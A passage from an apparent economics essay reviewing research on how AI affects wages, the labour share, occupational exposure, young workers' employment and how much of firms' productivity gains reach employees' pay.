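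The theorem is sound and nearly true by definition. The claim that real countries are above the peak depends on the estimate, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. Applied to the example at the start of this section, the estimate implies that a fall in the labour share from 60% to 57% would raise wages by about 13% and output per hour by about 19%, several times the 5.3% needed to keep wages from falling. For three of the 100 tasks to add that much output without extra capital, the new machines would have to do them more than 300 times as cheaply as people. A language model may be that much cheaper at drafting a form letter, but it is hard to believe that the average robot or office program installed between 1954 and 2019 was.

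A likely source of the large number is the way the formula treats capital. In its simplest case, where σ (the elasticity of substitution) equals 1, the effect of a 1% fall in the labour share on the wage is

s × ln k − 1 (in %)

Autor and Kausik estimate σ for the United States at 0.92, so this case is close to theirs. They measure k in dollars per hour worked, and their result implies an average k of around 180. With a labour share of 62%, the formula gives +2.2. But the choice of dollars is arbitrary. If the same capital is counted in thousands of dollars, k is 0.18 and the formula gives −2.1, so a falling labour share would cut wages. The full formula also depends on the unit. It implies that automation makes no difference to output at k = 1, so choosing dollars amounts to assuming that automation raises output in any economy with more than a dollar of capital per hour worked. The small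 standard error reflects uncertainty about σ and does not cover the choice of unit.

The simple formula also implies that wages peak when the labour share is 1 ÷ ln k, or about 19%. If that were right, technology could cut the US labour share from 60% to below 20% while wages kept rising. The data cannot establish such a surprising result, because the share moved by only a few percentage points over the 66 years they cover.

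Economists face a related problem when they divide wage growth between general productivity growth and the falling labour share. They calculate general productivity growth as the output growth left after accounting for extra hours and capital. That remainder already includes gains from automation, so the data alone can't show how much of the gain belongs to the falling labour share.

Autor and Kausik note that they assume perfect competition. If the labour share fell because firms gained power over prices or extracted income from their workers, they would expect wages to fall directly, with no offsetting gain in output. When firms begin to charge 10% above cost, for example, the labour share falls but output does not grow, so real pay falls about 9%. Automation that lowered the share by the same amount might raise pay. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline in the labour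 share since 2000 came from technology, so the decline's effect on wages would be uncertain even if the true value of the 2.40 figure were known.

Constant returns are a reasonable assumption for bakeries but less so for AI, because training a large model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. An AI business that doubles its inputs more than doubles its output, since it does not have to train the model again. The best labour share for workers would then depend on the size of the market as well as on capital per hour. Fixed training costs also favour a few large suppliers, which makes perfect competition less likely.

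The theorem concerns the average wage, which can rise because only managers get raises, or because low-paid people lose their jobs and are no longer counted. Autor and Kausik accept that a fall in the labour share may raise inequality and cut wages in some sectors even when the average goes up. They also worry about the political effects, because mineral-rich countries, where labour typically receives a small share of income, often have wide gaps in wealth and poor records of democratic freedom. They cite Norway as a counterexample because its government invests the oil revenue in a public fund.

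*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a more cautious version of the same conclusion by a different route. In its model, more AI capital always raises output per worker, and what happens to workers depends on how easily AI replaces them. The labour share falls only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1. The wage rises only if that elasticity is below 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is a third, the results are:

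| Elasticity between labour and AI | Output per worker | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Between 1 and 3 | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Above 3 | Rises | Falls | Falls |

The paper treats the middle row, in which workers earn more but receive a smaller share of the total, as the realistic one. This is a reasonable guess for AI that people use as a tool. An AI system that can do a whole job alone is closer to a perfect substitute for workers, so it belongs in the last row.

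### Several kinds of worker

Even a correct answer about the average wage can hide large losses. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, built a model with three kinds of worker and made AI itself a product of labour:

- Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can do, such as customer service, translation, legal clerking and routine coding. Some of them can also find work helping to train and check AI.
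- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and are also useful in other industries.
- Workers specific to final goods, such as nurses, teachers, shop staff and many managers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

AI has no effect until it is productive enough to compete on cost with the workers it can replace. Their wage then equals the price of the AI that does the same work, so it falls as AI improves. Some of these workers move into AI production, which slows the fall but does not stop it. Once AI has taken over all of their old tasks, the transition ends and their wage grows again in line with GDP, from a much lower level.

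Jackson and Kanik plot a case in which the three groups start out equally large and equally paid, and AI production relies equally on substitutable and complementary workers. Their equations give these results, with pre-AI levels set at 100:

| | Before AI | End of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 110 |
| Substitutable workers' wage | 100 | 55 |
| Complementary workers' wage | 100 | 165 |
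| Final-goods workers' wage | 100 | 110 |

Workers whom AI can replace regain their pre-AI wage only when AI is about ten times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. By then, nurses and teachers earn twice their pre-AI wage, and AI engineers earn three times theirs. If the workers AI can replace cannot find any work in AI production, their wage never recovers.

The competitive version of this model has no capital owners, so all income goes to workers and the labour share stays at 100%. The average wage rises 10%, which is a good outcome by the standard of Autor and Kausik's theorem, yet a third of the workforce loses almost half its pay. The working class includes both losers, such as translators' assistants and call-centre agents, and winners, such as shop assistants, whose pay grows with the economy.

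Retraining some substitutable workers as engineers raises their pay, but the wage gap between the two groups stays the same during the transition. The extra engineers make AI cheaper to build, and cheaper AI lowers the wage of the remaining substitutable workers. A single AI supplier charges more and sells less than competing suppliers would, so substitutable workers lose less and engineers gain less. Total output is also lower, and part of it goes to the supplier as profit.

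The outlook for wages is much better under other assumptions about how easily people change jobs. In a January 2026 paper, which the Berlin research institute RFBerlin summarises in *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, Fenella Carpena and Simon Galle estimated that language models raise real income by 8.7% and real wages in every occupation. Scientific technicians and administrative staff gain least. People who did not finish high school gain most, about 9.3%, because many of them do manual work that language models cannot do but buy goods that the models make cheaper.

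Carpena and Galle's results differ from Jackson and Kanik's mainly because Carpena and Galle let workers leave the occupations that AI affects most. The employment share of scientific technicians falls by about 2.5% and that of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5%, which narrows the gaps in wage growth between occupations. If moving is hard enough, some wages fall even though total income rises. Firms may also need as many people as before if AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy much more of it.

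The 8.7% figure itself deserves little weight. Carpena and Galle took the productivity gains measured in experiments with management consultants using AI and scaled them to other occupations by how exposed each job is to language models. They say this requires strong assumptions. An administrator's gain may be very different from a consultant's, and AI that does a whole task would have a different effect from AI that helps a consultant do it faster.

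Models of this kind also leave out most of the adjustment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that they usually compare the economy before a technology arrives with the economy after everyone has adapted to it. In between, a displaced worker may spend months unemployed, find that employers don't want their skills, or never earn their old wage again. A 50-year-old claims handler who loses a job to software in 2026 could retire before the economy has adapted.

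## Which workers gain and which lose

Jackson and Kanik's model divides people by whether AI can do their work, but most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. An aircraft mechanic diagnoses a fault, replaces a part and fills in a form. A tool that fills in the form gives the mechanic more time for repairs, but a tool that diagnoses the fault may mean the airline doesn't need a trained mechanic.

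### What makes a skill well paid

US air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, although both jobs consist of directing traffic safely. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, attribute the gap mainly to scarcity. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days. Controllers need two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship, so they are hard to replace. Acemoglu and his coauthors call the know-how that a particular task requires "expertise", and argue that it earns a high wage only if employers need it and few people have it.

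Technology can change both the demand for a skill and the number of people who have it. AI translation has reduced demand for translators, while large data sets created demand for data scientists, a job title that dates from 2008. About 246,000 Americans were data scientists in 2024, and their median pay was $113,000. A tool can also make people better at their jobs and still lower their pay, if it makes many other people just as good.

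### Five categories of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technologies by what they do to expertise. Most of their examples come from electrical work:

| Category | What it does | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Speeds up workers at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
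| Capital-augmenting | Improves a machine already in use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating | Takes over tasks from workers | A robot installs the cable | Down | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less-trained people do specialists' tasks | A clip-on oximeter measures blood oxygen without a lab | Up for newcomers, may fall for specialists | Unclear |
| Task-creating | Creates work that needs new know-how | Fibre-optic cabling, lighting that senses occupants | Up | Rises |

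A tool that only makes workers faster can still lower their pay. If electricians install twice as much cable per hour and the price of installation falls by more than half, they earn less per hour. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore count only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new work also pays a premium because few people yet know how to do it.

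The workers who lose jobs to automation are often not the ones who get the new jobs. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared across the full range of occupations, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, automation removed mainly production and clerical work, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more formal education. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the new work mostly did not provide a path for displaced workers without degrees. Some new work also pays badly. Amazon, for example, created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery, where newcomers learn the tasks quickly.

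### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

About 161,000 people maintained aircraft in the United States in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and federal certification. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for them:

- The Automator watches through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and tells the wearer what to do. Anyone who can use a screwdriver and follow instructions can do the job. Airlines would stop paying for training they no longer need, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.
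- The Assistant works with a trained mechanic, who uploads test data, photographs and notes. It suggests further tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics can then handle rarer faults, and new ones become experts sooner.
- Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does that work yet, so the newcomers take nobody's job.

The Assistant extends training, but experienced mechanics still lose because they face more competition from juniors. The paper describes it as partly task-creating and partly expertise-levelling.

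The Assistant could also become the Automator without any change of purpose. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because only a replacement has to be nearly flawless. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor even though it can't diagnose anything. That argument was reasonable in February 2026, but it depends on AI remaining unreliable. Once the Assistant's advice is almost always right, the mechanic's judgement adds little, and certification rules may be all that stops the airline from hiring someone cheaper.

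### Do the categories identify helpful technology?

Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The economist Joshua Gans sees a paradox in this definition, because expanding a capability normally makes it less scarce and therefore less valuable. For example, people who could read earned a premium when few others could, and universal education removed it. By Acemoglu and colleagues' reasoning, schooling is expertise-levelling and so not unambiguously pro-worker, though hardly anybody would say that it harmed workers.

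Gans also doubts that anyone can classify a tool in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues call an AI teaching aid pro-worker because teachers would do more sophisticated work and schools might hire more of them. But the same aid could let many more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. Gans would start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists do with pollution.

The point about prediction is right. The categories describe what a technology turned out to do, but buyers and governments have to decide before they know that. The paradox is less serious, because expertise can spread and stay valuable if demand for it grows faster than the supply of trained people, as seems to have happened with data scientists.

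The schooling example mostly shows that the label "pro-worker" is too strict. Acemoglu and colleagues call expertise-levelling ambiguous, not harmful, and say who benefits. Their example is ride-hailing apps, which let people work as drivers without knowing a city's streets or owning a taxi licence. The number of US taxi and chauffeur drivers rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Established drivers lost, and many people whose other options were worse gained. Reporting these two groups separately is more informative than deciding whether the apps were pro-worker.

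### Expert and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) makes the testable prediction that automation's effect on a job depends on whether it removes the tasks that need more expertise or those that need less. Suppose a clerk spends half the day reconciling accounts, which is worth $40 an hour to the employer, and half typing in invoices, which is worth $20, for an average of $30. If software takes over the typing and the firm has enough accounts to fill the day, the clerk's work is worth $40 an hour, but people who can only type no longer qualify. If software takes over the reconciling instead, the work is worth $20 an hour and anyone who can type can apply.

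Lecture slides from MIT (2026) set out the predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| | Inexpert tasks automated | Expert tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise in the remaining work | Rises | Falls |
| Wages | Rise | Flat or fall |
| Employment | Flat or falls | Rises |

Autor and Thompson found this pattern in US data covering more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018, according to MIT Sloan. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson on taxi drivers, whose wages fell and whose numbers grew because satellite navigation automated their knowledge of the streets. For accounting clerks, wages rose and the number of jobs fell.

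Some of the wage effect probably comes from less skilled people leaving the occupation, which raises its average wage even if nobody gets a raise. People who lose typing jobs do not benefit from higher pay for accounting clerks. The results also predate generative AI, which can take over expert tasks, such as drafting and diagnosis, that older software could not.

The distinction between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them still explains why the same workers welcome one tool and fight another. Hollywood screenwriters accepted word processors, which saved them typing. In 2023 they went on strike, partly because they feared studios would use AI to write the stories.

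### The customer-support study

The customer-support study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), which found a 15% average gain, is also the most detailed evidence on AI and skill. Less experienced agents improved by 30 to 35%, according to *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026), while the top fifth barely got faster and the quality of their work declined slightly. In the terms of the five categories, the tool levelled expertise. It seems to have done so by passing the practices of strong agents on to weaker ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment in Alibaba's customer service, gives the same interpretation.

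AI's effect on pay depends on the price of the service. Suppose a novice resolves 2 issues an hour and an expert resolves 3, there are equal numbers of each, and customers pay $10 per issue. Suppose also that AI makes novices 35% faster and leaves experts' speed unchanged.

| | Before AI | With AI, same price | With AI, same total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per issue | $10 | $10 | $8.77 |
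| Value of a novice's hour | $20 | $27 | $23.68 |
| Value of an expert's hour | $30 | $30 | $26.32 |
| Expert's premium over a novice | 50% | 11% | 11% |

An expert used to be worth 1.5 novices and is now worth 1.11, so the most an employer would pay for experience shrinks, whatever happens to the price. If customers want enough more issues resolved to keep the price the same, novices gain and an expert's hour keeps its value, though the expert's lead over novices shrinks. If customers spend the same total as before, the price falls by 12%, and so does the value of an expert's hour. Novices also lose if the price falls by more than 26%. The table shows what an hour is worth to the employer, which limits pay but doesn't predict it. Firms that pay by the hour may keep most of the novices' gain.

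Other studies found that AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. Imas describes an experiment that gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and let them choose what to ask. The average effect was zero, but revenue rose by more than 15% at the stronger businesses and fell by about 8% at the weaker ones, whose owners had asked about harder, more open-ended problems. An internal evaluation at Google found larger gains for senior developers, who are probably better at checking code. Novices seem to gain most when the employer picks the task and builds the tool into the work. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff.

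A novice who relies on AI may also fail to become an expert. In an experiment with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, those who delegated heavily to AI scored below 40% on a test of what they had learned. Developers who asked AI for explanations did about as well as those who worked without it.

### Who is exposed

Researchers usually call an occupation exposed if AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. Exposed workers may gain or lose. Some studies measure exposure by asking a language model to rate each task, and others by counting what people use AI for. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, published in early 2025, and found that better-paid and better-educated Americans were more exposed.

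Working-class jobs differ widely in their exposure to AI. Clerical workers are among the most exposed people in the economy, while manual and personal-service workers are among the least. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* places customer service representatives in the most exposed fifth of occupations, alongside software developers. Stock clerks are in the second least exposed fifth, and home health aides are split between the two least exposed fifths. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks also have fairly high exposure. Sales and financial managers have fairly low exposure for people who could work from home. Among workers aged 22 to 25, 44% of women are in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men.

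Equitable Growth also found that wages are lower in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude and higher in those where they work through tasks with it. AI is very unlikely to have caused these differences, because the data compare occupations at one moment, soon after chatbots arrived, and the pay differences are much older than that. The article nevertheless treats them as effects of AI, estimating that a 1% rise in exposure to automating use cuts wages by 2.3%.

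Workers with little exposure to chatbots can still lose their jobs to other kinds of automation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that warehouse automation threatens many of the Amazon jobs and that self-driving taxis could end the work of ride-hailing drivers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment at firms that use the payroll company ADP, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in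 the sample rose by 6%.

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young people left these jobs also fell, at least as much as in other jobs. Base pay has hardly changed with exposure, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. The decline in employment is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it is larger in work that depends on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on practice.

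This can be consistent with the customer-support study, in which novices' productivity rose the most. If novices become 35% more productive and the amount of work stays the same, an employer needs 26% fewer of them. The best tools of 2026 can also complete many of the simple tasks that employers used to hire beginners to do.

The cause is still uncertain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results do not show that AI caused the decline. They find a fall of about 18 percentage points for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 after adjusting for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Some of the fall could therefore reflect a weak market for graduates generally. The end of the pandemic boom in exposed occupations can't explain the fall since November 2022, because the boom had unwound by then.

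The gap between the most and least exposed occupations also depends heavily on the data used. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll sample and only 2 in a national survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. That could be consistent with the payroll gap if graduates who can't find jobs in exposed occupations take other ones.

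The strongest evidence against AI as the cause of falling employment among young workers comes from Denmark, where their employment in exposed occupations also fell. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a large survey of workers to government records and compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. The workplaces that encouraged it did not cut young workers' jobs any faster. If chatbots were replacing beginners at the firms that used them, a difference should have appeared.

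This is better evidence than a comparison of occupations, but the records end in December 2024, when firms mostly had chatbots that answered questions, not agents that finish tasks. The comparison also can't detect an effect that reaches all firms alike. For example, employers that expect AI to do the work soon may stop hiring beginners before they buy any AI tools. The Danish result makes it unlikely that chatbots caused the early part of the decline by replacing staff at the firms that adopted them, but it doesn't explain why the American gap kept widening in 2025 and 2026.

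### Call centres

One would expect the clearest losses in call centres, where staff do clerical work that AI can increasingly do alone. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

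The decline in call-centre employment started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing. This pattern fits an AI explanation better than a general slowdown. Managers are also planning for the change. The head of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

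Workers who leave seldom move up. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data work, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippines is an exception so far. Its contact-centre and outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry has still cut its best-case target for 2028, which covers all outsourcing and IT services, from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. Jobs can grow in one country while the world total falls if companies move work there from more expensive countries, and AI may help them do so. Emma Harrington, an economist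 at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when software handles language. An early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%.

Autor and Thompson's theory would similarly predict that when a tool supplies the expert part of a support job, more people can do it, including people in countries with lower wages. Employment in those countries would grow, while experienced agents elsewhere would lose their advantage. This prediction holds only while the job still needs a person, because software that handles the whole conversation removes the job in both lower-wage and higher-wage countries.

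## How much of a firm's gain reaches its employees' pay

AI can raise what an employee produces, and economists usually model how the firm and the employee divide that gain as a bargain. The employee won't stay for less than the next best job pays, and the firm won't pay more than the employee's work brings in, so pay ends up somewhere between the two.

### The bargaining formula

The simplest version of the model is

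wage = outside option + bargaining share × (value produced − outside option)

The outside option is what the employee could earn by leaving. Value produced is what the employee's work earns the firm after paying for materials, equipment and software, so a more expensive AI subscription lowers it. The bargaining share is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the gap between these two amounts that goes to the employee.

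Suppose an employee produces $60,000 a year, could earn $40,000 elsewhere and has a bargaining share of 0.3. The employee gets 30% of the $20,000 gap, or $6,000, so pay is $46,000. That $6,000 is the worker rent, the part of the wage above the outside option. The table shows what could happen if AI raises the employee's output to $70,000.

| | Value produced | Outside option | Bargaining share | Pay | Firm keeps |
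|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $40,000 | 0.3 | $46,000 | $14,000 |
| Only output changes | $70,000 | $40,000 | 0.3 | $49,000 | $21,000 |
| Other jobs get worse | $70,000 | $35,000 | 0.3 | $45,500 | $24,500 |
| The employee becomes easier to replace | $70,000 | $40,000 | 0.2 | $46,000 | $24,000 |
| Other employers want the new skill | $70,000 | $45,000 | 0.3 | $52,500 | $17,500 |

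If only output changes, the extra $10,000 raises pay by $3,000, a pass-through of 30 cents per dollar. In percentages, output rises 16.7% and pay 6.5%, so pay rises about 0.4% for each 1% rise in output. If AI also cuts the outside option to $35,000, pay falls to $45,500, which is $500 less than before even though output is $10,000 higher. Each dollar off the outside option lowers this employee's pay by 70 cents, so a fall of about $4,300 cancels the whole raise.

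When one firm buys AI, it rarely changes what its employees could earn elsewhere, so an early adopter's staff are probably in the second row. Once most employers have the same software, that changes, and pay could rise or fall. Studies that compare people or firms using AI with those not using it largely miss this market-wide change.

### What employees received when firms won patents

Patents offer a good test of the second row, because a patent raises one firm's income and leaves other employers as they were. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Kline, Petkova and colleagues studied American firms that applied for their first patent between about 2001 and 2011. They compared those whose applications the patent office initially allowed with those in the same technology and year whose applications it initially rejected. The two groups were on similar paths before the decision, so the rejected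 firms show roughly what would have happened without the patent. The researchers took every employee's pay from tax records.

A patent in the most valuable fifth raised a firm's surplus (pay plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so employees received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. A 1% rise in surplus per employee raised pay by about 0.35%. Low-value patents changed neither surplus nor pay, which suggests that other differences between the firms did not cause these results.

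The average hides large differences:

- People who already worked at the firm in the year it applied gained about $7,800 a year, or 11%. They received 61 cents of each extra dollar, or 48 cents if the inventors are left out.
- New hires started on the same pay as before.
- The gains went mainly to the best-paid quarter of each firm's staff and to its officers, who are managers.
- Men gained more than women.

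A clerk who joined a firm after it received a valuable patent gained little or nothing, even though the average employee gained $3,700. Kline and colleagues attribute this to how hard employees are to replace. Employees were more likely to stay after the patent, especially in the groups that got the largest raises. They estimate that replacing an experienced employee at such a firm costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and that experienced staff receive nearly three-quarters of that cost as extra pay.

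Employees will probably get less of a firm's gain from AI than the 30 cents on the dollar found in the patent study. A patent stops rivals from copying the product, so the firm has a gain to share for years, whereas rivals can buy the same AI. A patent also leaves employees as hard to replace as before, but a support tool that gives novices the habits of the best agents makes those agents easier to replace (fourth row of the table). Half the firms in the patent study also had 17 employees or fewer when they applied, and losing one experienced person matters more at that size than in a call centre with 2,000 seats.

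### Two years of chatbots in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on AI and individual pay comes from the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They then used government records to compare how pay changed for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation between November 2022 and December 2024.

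Chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users of the same occupation, age, gender and experience if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4% more if it didn't. But these gaps existed before chatbots did. Since ChatGPT's release, users' earnings have grown no faster than non-users', and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. Economists once mistook a similar pay gap for an effect of computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that people who used a computer at work earned more. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar gap for people who used pencils, suggesting that better-paid people were simply more likely to have computers.

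Pay did not rise faster either for daily users, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, or people whose employer supplied a chatbot and trained them to use it. Nor did users' pay rise faster in any single occupation, though those estimates are less precise. Teachers' pay follows collective agreements, so a quick response would be unlikely, but Danish software developers and marketers negotiate individually and their pay didn't respond. Asked directly in the survey, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

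AI users mostly filled the time they saved with more work. About 85% spent some of it on other tasks, around 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. Employers therefore got extra work for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure what that work was worth because their company accounts end in 2022.

An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), did estimate pass-through, using records up to June 2024. It reported that users saved 2.8% of their working hours on average and that 3 to 7% of this gain reached them as higher earnings. For someone earning $60,000, the time saved is worth $1,680 a year, and 3 to 7% of that is between $50 and $118.

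The average user's gain was too small to compare this result fairly with the patent result, which looks far better. At the patent rate of 0.35% more pay for each 1% of gain, a 2.8% gain would raise pay by about 1%. The later study can rule out only effects above 2%, so it can't distinguish sharing at the patent rate from no sharing. The heavy users are better evidence. An hour a day is about an eighth of the working day, so the patent rate would predict a raise of more than 4%, but no such raise appeared. Some of these users may have overestimated the time they saved, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge.

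They also find the result odd in theory. If a worker learns to use a chatbot independently, the skill should be worth as much to other employers, and competition for that worker should push pay up. If the employer bought the tool and organised the training, it might keep more of the gain, but the patent study suggests that it would share some. Pay didn't rise for either group of workers. Employees may like working with chatbots and accept easier or more interesting work in place of a raise.

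### Users who changed occupation

Chatbot users who moved to a new occupation between November 2022 and December 2024 did see their earnings rise, by 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish employees. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter better-paid work by supplying know-how they lack. This would match the last row of the table, where AI raises workers' outside option.

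The 12 points are weak evidence for that idea. The comparison group is all other workers, most of whom stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because the new job pays more. A fair test would compare chatbot users who changed occupation with people who changed occupation without using chatbots. Moving to occupations that generally pay more accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points.

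There is better evidence that chatbot users change occupation more often. By December 2024, they were working more hours than non-users in newly entered occupations, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. There was no such gap before ChatGPT. The difference was clearest in IT support and also appeared to some extent among office clerks. Newcomers to these jobs can choose their tools and need no licence. There was no difference among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training. We would expect this pattern if chatbots were making up for missing know-how, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who have just started a job have more questions.

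Even if chatbots caused every one of these moves, the effect on average pay would be small. If an extra 4% of people gain 12 points, the average user's earnings rise by about half a point, well inside the 2% margin. For a clerk who becomes an IT support specialist, though, the move could still be the largest gain available from AI.

### What German tax advisers expect to pay

Employers' plans also provide evidence, and an experiment can show how news about AI changes them. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and collected 1,736 usable responses. Half of the practices had nine employees or fewer. Each adviser guessed what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. A randomly chosen three-quarters then saw official expert estimates for some or all of these occupations: 100%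 for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Nearly everyone had guessed too low. Advisers who saw all four figures raised their own estimate for clerks by 13 points on average.

They also became more optimistic about their business, but hardly more generous:

| Expected change | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +12.2% | +1.6 points |
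| Profit | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Wages | +6.3% | +0.3 points |

Hiring and firing plans and expected costs did not change measurably. The wage effect is statistically significant but tiny. The three figures are percentages of different amounts, so they don't give pass-through directly. If a practice pays half its revenue in wages, wages rise by about 9 cents for each extra euro of revenue, less than a third of the patent figure.

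Owners of German tax practices are well placed to gain from higher productivity. The government fixes fees for many standard services and professional rules restrict competition, so a practice that becomes more efficient can serve more clients without cutting its prices. Clerks should also have been in a strong position, because there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023, but their employers still did not plan to share much of the gain with them. Brüll and colleagues cite a similar case from Rostam-Afschar and Strohmaier (2019), who found that an unexpected 10% rise in the regulated fees of German architects and engineers raised employers' net income by 8% but did not raise employees' wages.

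The respondents reported expectations, and an employer who plans no raise may have to give one when an employee threatens to leave. About three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed, so part of their "profit" is pay for their own work. The experiment is still useful because it separates the expected gain from everything else that affects pay in a given year.

### Wages at firms that adopted AI

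Three studies from 2026 compare firms or workers after adoption, and their results on pay differ.

*Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a set of slides from Denmark's central bank, compares Danish firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. Over two years, employment at the adopters fell about 8% below its earlier trend, mainly because they hired fewer people under 30. The average hourly wage did not change. If output held up, these firms match the "staff cut" column of the example firm, where total wage costs fall and the people who stay earn the same. The slides do not report output, so pass-through can't be calculated.

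Bonin and colleagues warn that their comparison could miss a change in wages. If bookkeepers can easily move between firms, adopters and non-adopters have to pay them about the same, so AI could lower the pay of every bookkeeper in Denmark without opening a gap between the two groups of firms. The fall in employment conflicts with Humlum and Vestergaard's finding that workplaces encouraging chatbots changed their total hours by no more than 2%. But the studies define adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues use a 2023 survey of firms about AI in general, while Humlum and Vestergaard use a late 2024 survey of workers about whether their employer encouraged chatbots. The 8% estimate also assumes that each adopter would have kept growing at its pre-2023 pace, which is doubtful for firms that had just had several good years.

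*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) links US tax records up to 2023 to a compulsory government survey of businesses. At firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022, it compares employees in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with their colleagues. After adoption, the most exposed employees' wages grew 2 to 3% faster. Gains were larger in occupations where firms did their own AI research, such as engineering.

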